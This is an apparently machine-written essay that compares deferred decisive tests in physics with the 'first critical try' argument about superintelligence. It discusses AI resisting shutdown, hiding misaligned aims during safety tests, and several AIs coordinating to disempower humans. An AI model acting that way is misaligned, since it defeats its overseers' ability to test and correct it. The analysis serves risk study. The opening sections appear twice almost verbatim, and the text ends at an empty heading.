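# Deferred tests in physics and the decisive test of claims about superintelligence

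## How physics waits for a decisive experiment

A superintelligence is an AI system, or group of systems, far more capable than humans at nearly every task that confers power. Nobody has built one, but researchers have written a good deal about how one would behave. Much of that writing belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how highly capable goal-directed agents would reason and act. A typical claim from this field is that an agent with almost any long-range goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal while off.

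Today's AI models are poor tests of such a claim. A chatbot that accepts shutdown may do so because it has no long-term goals, or because resistance would fail, and a superintelligence might differ on both points. So when critics cite the mostly good behaviour of current models, defenders often answer that their claims are about superintelligence and that current models cannot test them.

### The defence and the argument built on it

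Thane Ruthenis's essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) states this defence in full. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) According to the essay, the older arguments about AI risk concern agents that model the world and plan in it as humans do, but with far more processing power and different values. The reassuring evidence comes from large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Nobody has shown that the two classes of system overlap, so findings about language models need not apply to such agents, just as studying the computer-controlled opponents in shooter games around 2000 would not have explained how a language model computes. A commenter on the essay objected that careful experiments on current models could yield significant data. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate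 but kept the core of the argument.

AI systems built on language models have made outstanding scientific discoveries, most plainly in mathematics. Ruthenis's essay predicted that language models would not do this, however far companies scaled them up, and held that the same cap limited both their abilities and their danger. A defender can say that developers now train these systems differently and that the systems have left the harmless class. But then they are moving into the class that the older arguments are about, and experiments on them are relevant. If they are still harmless, ability and danger do not share a cap. I think "nearly no data" is too strong in either case, though neither makes present systems a decisive test of any claim about superintelligence.

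## How physics waits for a decisive experiment

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far more capable than humans at nearly every task that confers power. Nobody has built one, but researchers have written a good deal about how one would behave. Much of that writing belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how highly capable goal-directed agents would reason and act. A typical claim is that an agent with almost any long-range goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

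Present AI models are a poor test of such a claim. A chatbot may accept shutdown because it has no long-term goals or because resistance would fail, and a superintelligence might differ on both points. So when critics cite the mostly good behaviour of today's models, defenders often answer that these models cannot test their claims about superintelligence.

### The defence and the argument built on it

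Thane Ruthenis's essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) states this defence in full. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the breadth of human ability.) The older arguments about AI risk concern agents that model the world and plan in it as humans do, but with inhuman processing power and values. The reassuring evidence comes from large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. The essay argues that nobody has shown that these two classes of system overlap, so findings about language models need not apply to the agents, just as studying the computer-controlled opponents in shooter games around 2000 would not have explained how a language model computes. A commenter on the essay objected that careful experiments on current models could yield significant data. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate but kept the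 core of the argument.

Ruthenis's essay expected language models to make no outstanding scientific discoveries, however far companies scaled them up, and held that the same limit capped both their abilities and their danger. AI systems built on language models have since made such discoveries, most clearly in mathematics. If these systems have left the harmless class because developers now train them differently, as a defender could argue, then they are moving into the class that the older arguments are about, and experiments on them are relevant after all. If they are still harmless, ability and danger do not share a limit. Either way, "nearly no data" looks too strong, though testing a present system still cannot settle what a superintelligence would do.

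In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The three critics ask for a theory supported by some evidence, and they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligences. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence.

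The term "falsifiability" goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific idea must be open to refutation, as the physics magazine Symmetry recounts in *falsifiability and physics*. Strictly speaking, the claim that a superintelligence with long-range goals would resist shutdown meets that standard, because one that let people switch it off at will would count against it. But that observation could be made only once a superintelligence exists.

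Defenders of claims about superintelligence turn to physics. In *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect?*, Vojta Kovarik asked for theories now known to be correct that would have looked unfalsifiable in a different setting, and offered Newton's gravity. People who had spent their lives in an underground bunker would see things fall but would never see two objects attract each other, and would find Newton's theory needlessly strange. The example is instructive partly because it fails, since the theory could be tested in the bunker. The residents would need only the idea of hanging small lead balls from a fine wire, bringing large ones near and measuring the pull, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s.

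A decisive test is an observation that would settle a claim under the conditions the claim is about. A deferred test is a decisive test that nobody can run yet but people expect to be able to run later. A partial test is a survivable test, on a weaker system or under milder conditions, whose result people use as evidence about the decisive case. For Newton's theory in the bunker, observing the planets is a deferred test and the experiment with lead balls is a partial test.

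The argument about superintelligence then runs as follows.

1. Some claims about superintelligence describe behaviour that would appear only in systems far more capable than today's.
2. Experiments on today's systems therefore cannot settle those claims, though they may bear on them.
3. The lack of a decisive test does not show that a claim is false. Physicists have held on to theories for decades before anyone could run the decisive experiment, and some of those theories passed.
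4. Physicists could afford to wait, because neither the delay nor the experiment put much at risk, and because they could repeat an experiment that went wrong.
5. The decisive test of a claim about superintelligence may consist of running a superintelligence. If the system turned out to be hostile and able to disempower everyone, nobody could run the test again.
6. People therefore have to decide whether to build such a system before they have the evidence that would settle how it behaves, and the example of physics does not show that waiting for that evidence is safe.

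People draw three different conclusions from this. Some say that theory alone may justify accepting the claims, since decisive evidence would come too late to use. Others leave the truth of the claims open and want to shift the burden of proof to developers, who would have to show that a superintelligence is safe before building it. Still others conclude that partial tests become more valuable, because people can learn from failing them. This last conclusion fits badly with the strongest form of the defence, because anyone who believes that present models yield almost no relevant data has little reason to fund tests on them.

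### General relativity from 1915 to 2015

General relativity, Albert Einstein's account of gravity as the curvature of space and time, is the usual example of a theory that waited for a decisive test. Einstein completed it in November 1915, and it immediately explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Mercury travels on an ellipse whose long axis slowly turns. Astronomers could explain most of the turning by the pull of the other planets, but a small remainder had puzzled them for decades. The review *Pulsars and Gravity* (2015) gives this remainder as 43 arcseconds per century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. Astronomers knew the number before Einstein explained it, which would normally weaken it as evidence, but his theory had no adjustable constant that he could have tuned to fit it.

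The 1919 eclipse was a riskier test. General relativity predicts that starlight passing close to the Sun bends by a definite angle, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. To test this, British astronomers photographed the stars around the darkened Sun on 29 May. *Falsifiable, Not Verifiable*, a chapter of an online book, points out that the plates might well have shown some other angle and refuted the theory. The astronomers reported agreement with Einstein. Their measurements were rough, but anyone who doubted them could repeat the test at a later eclipse, as astronomers did.

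Neither success provided much evidence about another consequence of the theory. In 1916 Einstein worked out that accelerating masses should emit gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that carry energy away. No instrument of the day was nearly sensitive enough to detect them, and the first direct test came 99 years later.

A partial test came after 58 years. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor, using the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, discovered a pulsar in orbit around another star. A pulsar is a neutron star, the collapsed core of a dead star, whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth as it spins. This one, PSR B1913+16, sends about 17 pulses a second, which makes it a very good clock. Its companion is also a neutron star, and the pair complete an orbit in 7.75 hours. The long axis of the orbit turns by 4.2 degrees a year, some 35,000 times as fast as Mercury's, as *Timing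 Measurements of the Relativistic Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16* (2010) notes. Both stars are so compact that tides and rotational bulges, which complicate the motion of ordinary stars, hardly affect their orbit.

If the two stars radiate gravitational waves, they lose energy, draw closer together and circle faster. Testing this requires a predicted rate, which depends on the stars' masses, and nobody can measure those directly. Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, used 9,257 pulse arrival times to determine the ordinary elements of the orbit and two relativistic effects. One is the turning of the orbit's long axis, and the other is the slowing of the pulsar's clock when it moves fast and close to its companion. Together these quantities fix the masses at 1.438 and 1.390 times that of the Sun. General relativity then predicts a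 single rate at which the orbit shrinks, with no parameters left to adjust.

The measured period $P$ is about 27,907 seconds, and it shrinks at a rate $\dot P$ of $-2.423 \times 10^{-12}$ seconds per second, or 76 millionths of a second a year. That is hopeless to see in one orbit, but the effect accumulates. After a time $t$ the stars reach their closest approach early by about

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{|\dot P|}{P}\,t^2,$$

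which comes to roughly 39 seconds after thirty years.

The raw rate is almost 1 percent larger than the predicted one, which *Relativistic Binary Pulsar B1913+16*, an earlier analysis, puts at $-2.402 \times 10^{-12}$. The two differ because the solar system and the pulsar accelerate relative to each other as they move through the Galaxy, which slightly alters the rate observed from Earth. After correcting for this, Weisberg and Huang found a ratio of observed to predicted decay of 0.9983 ± 0.0016. A second system, PSR B1534+12, which Aleksander Wolszczan reported in 1991, has a brighter signal and a sharper pulse, and its orbit decays less than a tenth as fast. *Measurement of Relativistic Orbital Decay in the PSR B1534+12 Binary System* presents it as a chance to repeat and extend the test.

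Still, the evidence was indirect, because astronomers had measured an orbit losing the predicted amount of energy but had not detected a gravitational wave. The pulsar also moves at around a thousandth of the speed of light, so a rival theory could have agreed with Einstein's there and differed from it where gravity is much stronger.

The direct detection came on 14 September 2015, at the two detectors of the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott et al., 2016) describes a signal that rose in frequency from 35 to 250 hertz and at its peak stretched space by one part in $10^{21}$. That changed the length of LIGO's four-kilometre arms by about one four-hundredth of the width of a proton. Abbott and colleagues estimated that noise would imitate such a signal less than once in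 203,000 years. The signal's shape matched what general relativity predicts for the merger of two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses as they spiral together.

In *The basic physics of the binary black hole merger GW150914* (2016), the collaboration showed that the signal is visible in the filtered data without the wave shapes used in the search. This answers the concern that the test was circular because those shapes were calculated from the theory under test. A reader with a general physics background can estimate from the visible signal that each object had about 35 solar masses and that the two came within about 350 kilometres of each other while still in orbit.

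By then the black holes were moving at roughly half the speed of light, and the pulsar result still held. Its transfer, the degree to which a result from a partial test holds in the decisive case, was therefore excellent, though nobody could have established that from the pulsar alone.

This history supports the third premise, that a theory may wait decades for a decisive test and then pass it, but only for theories that already have a record of partial successes. General relativity explained Mercury's orbit from the start, passed the eclipse test within four years and passed the pulsar test long before LIGO, so the complaint made by Barnett and colleagues never applied to it. The comparison gives little support to a theory of superintelligence that has no partial successes.

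### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Experiments also go wrong, and a faulty result is worse than a longer wait. In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos had apparently travelled faster than light. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. These came from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, some 730 kilometres away. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, on a trip that takes light about 2.4 milliseconds. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the systematic uncertainty was 7.4.

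That put the result at 6.0 sigma, above the 5 sigma that particle physicists usually require for a discovery. If random error of the estimated size were the only cause, a deviation this large would occur far less often than once in a hundred million tries.

The team had been careful. They used 16,111 neutrino events, knew the distance between the two sites to within 20 centimetres, and had national metrology institutes calibrate and cross-check the clock link. They also declined to offer any theoretical interpretation and kept looking for a mistake. CERN said independent measurements were needed to settle whether the result was correct.

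One possible source of error was the statistical method used to time the neutrinos. The protons that produced them left CERN in bursts of 10.5 microseconds, so the team could not tell when a particular neutrino had set out and instead compared the overall shape of the bursts with the spread of arrivals. That autumn CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long. OPERA caught 20 clean events, each of which the team could match to its own pulse, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. This ruled out the statistical method as the cause, but it could not reveal the real fault, which was in timing equipment that both runs used.

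In December the team remeasured the delay in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the detector's underground master clock. It was 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. Less light got through, so the receiving electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the underground clock run behind and give the neutrinos timestamps that were too early. When technicians seated the connector properly, the delay fell from 41,068.6 to 40,994.1 nanoseconds, close to the old value. The team also found an oscillator with a slight frequency error, which had pushed the result in the opposite direction.

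Other experiments were meanwhile testing the claim. ICARUS, in the same underground laboratory but with its own timing system, measured seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found their speed consistent with that of light. In June 2012 CERN announced that results from four Gran Sasso experiments, including OPERA, were now consistent with light speed. The MINOS collaboration in the United States, which had planned its own measurement on a separate beam (CERN Courier, *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly*, 2011), reported the same in preliminary form. Adam and colleagues reanalysed their three years of data with the corrected delays, and the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, too small to distinguish from zero given statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds.

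The six-sigma significance was calculated from the errors the team knew about, which did not include a loose cable. Physicists found the fault because they could open up the apparatus, they had kept the raw data, and other groups had their own clocks. Relativity's track record also helped. Neutrinos from a supernova observed in 1987 had already limited any departure from light speed to two parts in a billion, though at much lower energies, and few physicists seem to have believed the anomaly even while they could not explain it.

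### Five conditions for safe waiting

Taken together, these cases suggest what makes it tolerable to leave a physical theory without its decisive test.

1. **Waiting does little irrecoverable harm.** Nobody suffered between 1916 and 2015 because physicists had not yet detected gravitational waves.
2. **The test itself is harmless.** Had Einstein been wrong about the waves, LIGO would have recorded noise.
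3. **Others can repeat the test.** ICARUS and MINOS could time neutrinos without using OPERA's clocks.
4. **People can correct errors afterwards.** OPERA's team could fix the connector and recompute results from data they had already taken.
5. **Nobody must stake lives on the theory meanwhile.** Satellite navigation does rely on relativity's account of how clocks run in orbit, but engineers could check those clocks before anyone steered by them.

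Meeting one condition can partly make up for failing another. Astronomers cannot rerun the merger of September 2015 or the supernova of 1987, but similar events keep arriving, and a misread signal injures nobody in the meantime. OPERA is the reverse case, in which a wrong answer passed every internal check but was corrected through repetition and repair. A test that people could neither repeat nor correct would have to be right the first time, and the OPERA team got its first answer wrong despite years of data and expert help.

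Waiting for a test can cause harm, and acting before the test carries a separate risk. With an untested drug, patients may die while doctors wait for the trial or because doctors prescribe the drug without it. Fundamental physics mostly avoids both problems. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, by the philosopher Richard Dawid (2017), contrasts it with medicine on this point. Medical researchers want a cure that is well enough tested to use, whereas fundamental physics aims at knowledge about the world. A physicist can believe for an entire career that a theory is probably right without ever having to do anything dangerous because of that belief.

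### String theory and the costs of waiting

String theory is the most extreme case in this comparison. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings in an attempt to describe gravity and the other forces together. In most versions, the strings could be detected directly only near the Planck energy, about $10^{19}$ billion electronvolts, which is roughly a million billion times the energy of collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

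Nobody has a plan or a date for a test at that scale, so string theory barely counts as having a deferred test.

The theory nevertheless meets the conditions about harm. Nobody loses anything irrecoverable while the question stays open, nobody's life depends on the answer, and theorists can revise or drop the theory if evidence turns against it. It is less clear that the test could be repeated, since a machine able to reach such energies, if anyone could ever build one, might well be the only one of its kind. It is also hard to say whether the test would be harmless, because nobody can describe the experiment, and physicists have had to argue for the safety of some real colliders before switching them on. Dawid observes that by 2017 many of the theory's exponents had trusted it to a high degree for over three decades without empirical confirmation. He defends part of that trust with what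 he calls non-empirical confirmation, but even if his defence fails, misplaced trust in the theory would endanger no one.

Waiting for a decisive experiment takes money and working years. LIGO received public money for decades before it detected anything, and that money could not go to other experiments. Dawid estimates that settling a theory in fundamental physics now takes longer than a generation of scientists, so people can spend their whole careers on an idea and retire without learning whether it was right. He also notes that a young physicist may pick the most popular theory because it offers the best job prospects. If enough of them do, a theory can keep its lead for reasons unrelated to whether it is true, and its rivals go undeveloped. Those physicists cannot recover the years they spent, but funders can redirect the money and later students can take up the neglected rivals.

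## Why the test of claims about superintelligence may arrive with the system itself

Physics can survive misplaced trust in a theory, but several writers on AI doubt that humanity could survive the same mistake with a theory of superintelligence. This concern predates today's AI systems.

### From trial and error to the "first critical try"

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage epidemics, car crashes and industrial accidents by living through many of them, but Bostrom pointed out that they cannot learn to manage extinction this way. They would have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before anything had gone wrong.

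Bostrom listed sudden disasters roughly in order of how likely he thought they were to cause extinction. He put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

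Bostrom's point applies to asteroids as much as to AI. It implies that people can't learn from the disaster itself, but they might still learn from smaller versions of it. Astronomers can study small asteroids safely, and a large one follows the same laws of motion. The later argument about AI gives a reason to think the smaller versions could be misleading.

In 2022, Yudkowsky gave a reason why the decisive test may arrive with the system itself, as part of a long list of grounds for expecting AI to kill everyone. He placed the danger at a threshold of capability, and one of his examples was an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The first time developers run a system above the threshold is the "first critical try", meaning the first build or release from which people could not recover if it failed badly enough. Yudkowsky accepted that developers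 could learn plenty from weaker systems beforehand, but he expected some faults to appear only in stronger ones. He thought that researchers with unlimited retries would find working methods within about a century. But they could not retry after a critical failure, and he doubted they would have a century, because he expected several other developers to catch up with the first within a couple of years.

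Nate Soares's *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) argued that people who use a very powerful AI for something important will rely on a new theory of how its mind works, and that this theory will have to succeed the first time. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its developers intend.) Soares called this worry something of a luxury, because nobody was close to a theory that explained even the laboratory data.

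Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and set it out at more length in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. Yudkowsky returned to it in 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He suggested "irretrievability" as a replacement for "one shot", which he thought too many people in AI safety had misread.

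### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the time before any AI could defeat humanity from the time after. This distinction is the basis for the argument that the test of claims about superintelligence may arrive with the system itself.

1. Before the change, no AI can disempower humanity, whether alone or together with other AIs. Developers can let a model misbehave in a test, study what went wrong and train another version.
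2. After many such rounds they settle on a method that seems to produce aligned models.
3. They build more capable systems. At some point one system, or several together, could disempower everyone, and a system that reasons correctly about its situation will notice.
4. The method now has to work under conditions in which nobody has tested it, because testing it there means running a system that could win.
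5. If the method works, people carry on, perhaps without realizing that anything was at stake. If it fails badly enough, nobody is left in a position to repair it.

Several things change at once in the third step. The system gains new options and knows that it has them. It may also think differently, since it is more capable than any system the developers studied. If AIs have designed their own successors by then, those successors may work quite differently inside. The developers also lose the ability to overrule the system, which they had relied on throughout testing.

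To show why this matters, Yudkowsky and Soares use an example Soares gave in 2023. Suppose people are considering making their colleague Bob the dictator of their country. They first make him mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses the position, and he behaves well. But the townspeople were watching, and they could have beaten him up or refused him the real job. Bob never had the option of sending the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial gives little idea of whether he would do that as the real dictator.

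Bob's good behaviour could mislead in two ways. He might be hiding a desire for power until he has the army, or he might be sincere and still change, because he has never faced so great a temptation. Safety tests on AI systems face both problems, and only the first requires the AI to be scheming. Yudkowsky compares the tests to finding out whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

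A small calculation shows how much concealment weakens a test. Suppose developers think a system equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for its chance, and suppose (the figures are invented) that a trustworthy system passes a certain test 99 percent of the time and a waiting one 95 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of trustworthiness by the ratio of those two rates:

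$$\frac{0.99}{0.95} \approx 1.04.$$

So a pass moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.04:1. A hundred passes would move them to roughly 62:1 if the waiting system's slips were independent. If the system never slips, a hundred passes would leave the odds at 1:1. The mock-dictator argument is therefore strongest for an AI that conceals its aims perfectly and weaker for one that conceals them fairly well.

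### Why a fake opportunity may not help

Developers could try to run the test before superintelligence arrives by making a weaker AI falsely believe that it could seize power, watching what it does, and training it to refrain. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, and that an AI whose operators tell it that it has a weapon is in a different position from one that has built a weapon itself and understands it in detail. A method that works on the fooled AI still has to work on the AI with a real weapon.

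This leaves developers to choose between a real opportunity, which makes the test as dangerous as the behavior it is meant to detect, and a fake one, which shows only how an AI behaves when it cannot tell that the opportunity is fake.

The reply proves that the two cases differ, but not by how much. It also assumes that a stronger AI would be sure its opportunity was real. An AI that had met many convincing fakes might suspect that a real opportunity was another fake and leave it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares are not very hopeful about this kind of idea. It depends heavily on the system staying unsure when it is best able to find out, and the same staged tests would be developers' only way to check whether it does.

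With a good enough theory of cognition, researchers might instead read an AI's internal states and predict which state it would enter if it really could take over. They could then produce a similar state in the laboratory and study it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is possible in principle, but object that researchers would have to rely on the theory to judge whether the two states are similar. Researchers can check the theory's predictions against laboratory states as often as they like, but they can't test whether the laboratory state matches the real one until a system has a real chance to betray them.

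In 2022 Yudkowsky added a rough estimate of how many problems might stay hidden. At some level of capability, an AI begins to deceive its programmers by acting better aligned than it is. He suggested that, knowing nothing else, one might guess that this problem appears midway through the sequence of problems superintelligence poses. About half of them would then arise only in systems that were already deceiving their programmers. The estimate is little more than an expression of ignorance, and the true share could be far lower or higher. Whatever the true share, researchers who wanted to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory, would have to foresee them all and create each one in a form whose solution would still work in the dangerous case.

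Yudkowsky and Soares also use an example from physics, in which aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy the planet if the delivery fails. Physicists have just discovered Newtonian mechanics, which has passed a thousand tests, and they ask for permission to launch. Their calculations would be wrong at speeds close to that of light. Almost the only warnings would be slight anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit, and a regulator would have to refuse the launch on that evidence.

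The example comes from the same history that defenders of untestable claims like to cite, but it concerns the theory that lost. Newton's mechanics had a far better record than any theory of AI, and it still failed outside the range in which it had been tested, though it kept working inside that range. Soares concluded that a powerful AI should be given the smallest task that would suffice, much as Newton's equations are accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit. It is hard to say whether any such task lies inside the tested range for AI, because nobody has equations that mark where that range ends.

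### Two lost spacecraft

Engineers have long built machines that they can test on the ground but cannot retrieve after launch. Yudkowsky uses two Mars missions to argue that such machines can easily fail despite prior testing and sound physics. The official records mostly support him, but they also show that he got some details wrong and that the lesson is more complicated than he suggests.

Viking 1 landed on Mars on 20 July 1976 and completed its main mission that November. It was still sending pictures and weather data in 1982, when three of its four batteries were losing capacity. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how engineers tried to restore the batteries by discharging them deeply. This worked for a while, but in one case 80 percent of the recovered capacity was lost within four months. In August, battery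 experts recommended shorter and less frequent charging, and the engineers sent the new routine to the lander by radio. After one of these transmissions, engineers lost contact with the lander. NASA dates the loss to 11 November 1982 and attributes it to a faulty command from Earth. According to Yudkowsky, the new battery software had overwritten the software that aimed the antenna.

The antenna lost its aim at Earth, not at the Viking orbiter as Yudkowsky writes. Controllers had switched the orbiter off in August 1980, and the lander was communicating directly with Earth. Mudgway's report otherwise strengthens Yudkowsky's case. The lander had two receivers, and one had failed before the antenna lost its aim. A low-gain antenna, which needs no careful aiming, fed the failed receiver. The working one was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, so every command from Earth depended on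 the aiming program.

Engineers spent four months sending commands based on the faults they could imagine. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, probably could not restore contact. Yudkowsky argues that radio updates had never made the lander accessible. The updates let engineers correct many errors from a distance, but not an error in the equipment that received them.

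Mars Observer was lost much earlier in its mission. The probe left Earth on 25 September 1992 and was due to enter orbit around Mars on 24 August 1993. About three days before that, it began to pressurize its fuel tanks. Controllers had programmed it to switch off its transmitter for ten minutes, because the shock of firing explosive valves might damage the transmitter's tubes. They expected about fourteen minutes of silence, including time for the equipment to warm up, but they never heard from the probe again.

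NASA appointed the Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) to find the cause. With no wreckage and no data from the crucial minutes, the board listed about 60 possible failures and eliminated those that did not fit the evidence. It thought the most probable cause was that oxidizer had leaked through valves into the tubing of the pressurization system during the eleven-month flight. When the tanks were pressurized, the oxidizer would have reacted with fuel inside the tubes and burst them, and the escaping propellant would have sent the craft into a spin. The board considered this explanation supported by laboratory work but not proven, and it kept three other causes on its list. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine was restarted, but the main engine was not due to fire until 68 hours after the pressurization.

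FYI's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), from a science policy news service, describes a decision that matters for the comparison with AI. The original plan was to pressurize the probe's tanks five days after launch. In February 1992, managers postponed this until the probe reached Mars because other spacecraft had run into trouble after pressurizing early. The board suspected that valves meant to hold for five days had leaked when they had to hold for eleven months. If so, the managers helped cause the loss by applying a valid lesson from earlier missions.

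The board's findings suggest that an imperfect test on Earth might have been enough, even though, as Yudkowsky stresses, no test could have reproduced eleven months in space exactly. After the loss, JPL measured how fast oxidizer passes through such valves, and other laboratories studied how the two propellants react when they mix in tubing. Engineers could have done similar work before the launch. The board criticized NASA and its contractors for relying too heavily on designs from Earth satellites, and wrote that even the unaltered systems should have been rechecked for a three-year interplanetary mission. One can blame the new conditions or the people who treated them as familiar, and the second explanation leaves more hope that careful testing can prevent such failures.

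The comparison with AI is weaker in some respects. Mars Observer flew once, whereas developers can run an AI model millions of times, copy it, alter it and examine its internal workings. The model's computers stay on Earth, where people can switch them off as long as the system has not found a way to prevent it. Yudkowsky also chose two missions that ended in failure, which do not show how often new spacecraft fail. Viking 1 had landed safely on its first attempt and kept working for six years after its main mission, so it is also an example of engineers getting something very hard right the first time.

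AI looks worse in other respects. A capable AI might behave differently because developers are testing it, which is not true of the vacuum of space when engineers test a probe. NASA also knew the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, while nobody has a comparable understanding of what happens inside a large AI model. AI developers might not survive a failure, whereas NASA could afterwards appoint a board, which could recommend that future craft keep transmitting through critical manoeuvres.

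### Four properties that people often run together

The statement that humanity has "one shot" at superintelligence combines four claims: that the test is dangerous, that nobody can repeat it, that its conditions are new, and that nobody may know when it is happening. Each can be true without the others.

| Event | Danger to people | Another try | Conditions | Warning of the moment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
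| Black hole merger observed in 2015 | None | Similar mergers keep arriving | Much stronger gravity than in earlier tests | None |
| Viking 1 battery update, 1982 | None | None for that lander | New instructions, familiar procedure | None, since it looked like maintenance |
| Mars Observer pressurization, 1993 | None | Only with another probe | Valves in use far longer than planned | Exact time known |
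| First AI able to disempower humanity | Possibly everyone | None if it takes over | New options and abilities | Possibly none |

Danger alone does not prevent learning. The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed people and made a region uninhabitable, but engineers studied it and modified other reactors of the same type.

An unrepeatable test is not dangerous in itself, as the supernova of 1987 showed. Danger and unrepeatability become the same problem only when the victims of the first test include the people who would run a second. Yudkowsky calls this "ruin," a gambler's term for a loss that leaves nothing to bet with. His example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began in 1929. French commanders expected an army to need at least three days to get through the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to bring up their own troops. German forces came through faster in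 1940, and France could not go back and extend the line.

The argument about AI depends mainly on novelty. If a superintelligence faced the same choices as earlier systems and made them in the same way, a long record of safe behaviour would apply to it too, and its first run would be no more worrying than the thousandth flight of a proven aircraft. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how new the conditions will be. Yudkowsky insists that the step to superintelligence will change conditions far more than the step from a test chamber to space. He gives reasons to expect a large change but no way to measure it.

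Developers may not know beforehand which AI release is the critical one. A rocket has a launch date, and everyone checks their work before it. But whether an AI could disempower humanity depends on its abilities and on the defences around it, and developers may misjudge both. The system might also hide its abilities. If it could have taken over but chose not to, people might never find out that they had passed a critical try. The Viking engineers had a similar problem on a small scale. They had sent commands to the lander for six years, and nothing marked the last ones as different. Developers who cannot identify the critical release in advance have to treat every candidate as critical, which is expensive and easy to neglect after a few uneventful releases.

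### When a critical try is worth worrying about

In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith showed that the fact that something is a "first critical try" proves little by itself. People make a critical try whenever they act on an assumption that would be disastrous if false. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes it contains no deadly poison, and will not learn from the mistake if it does. People accept this risk because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano is a critical try with respect to the assumption that it won't set off an eruption that ends humanity.

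People must also avoid any other failure they never want to see the first time and every time after, so the worry about AI needs a separate reason to expect failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it because they believe current methods do not give developers control over what an AI ends up wanting. A reader who rejects that belief can accept everything about the before/after gap and still consider the risk small.

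Carlsmith also noted that people sometimes succeed at complicated things on the first attempt, such as the Moon landing. They do this by practising in situations that are less dangerous but similar enough to teach them what they need. The distinctive claim about AI is that no safer practice will be similar enough. This is stronger than the claim that there is a first try, and it needs its own evidence.

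To say when the first critical try would occur, Carlsmith used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower all humans if one tried. Up to that point people are safe because AIs could not take over. From then on they are safe only if the AIs choose not to. He distinguished four kinds of advantage:

- **Unilateral:** one AI agent could take over without help from any other.
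- **Coordination:** a group of AI agents could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
- **Short-term correlation:** if a set of AI agents all sought power within a fairly short time, humans would lose control even though the agents had no common plan.
- **Long-term correlation:** the same would happen if they sought power over a longer time.

Carlsmith thought it plausible that people could keep any single AI from gaining a unilateral advantage by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But resisting a superhuman hacker may take superhuman defenders, and those would probably be AIs too. The more people rely on AIs to restrain one another, the more likely the AIs would be to win if they all joined forces. People could try to stop the AIs from communicating, but he expected this to be difficult with highly superintelligent systems.

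Blocking communication between AIs would not stop them from acting separately at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could give many of them the same opening, or one visible revolt could persuade others that their chance had come. If a second system escapes six months after the first, people may already have dealt with the first, but a gap of a few days might not give them enough time.

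The test may arrive with a single system, as in most versions of the story, or with a population of systems deployed at different times. Each kind of advantage has its own first critical try, and getting through one does not remove the others. A more capable AI built later would also be a critical try, even if the first had turned out well. People also disagree about whether such a gradual build-up still amounts to one unrepeatable test.

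### What people can still learn beforehand

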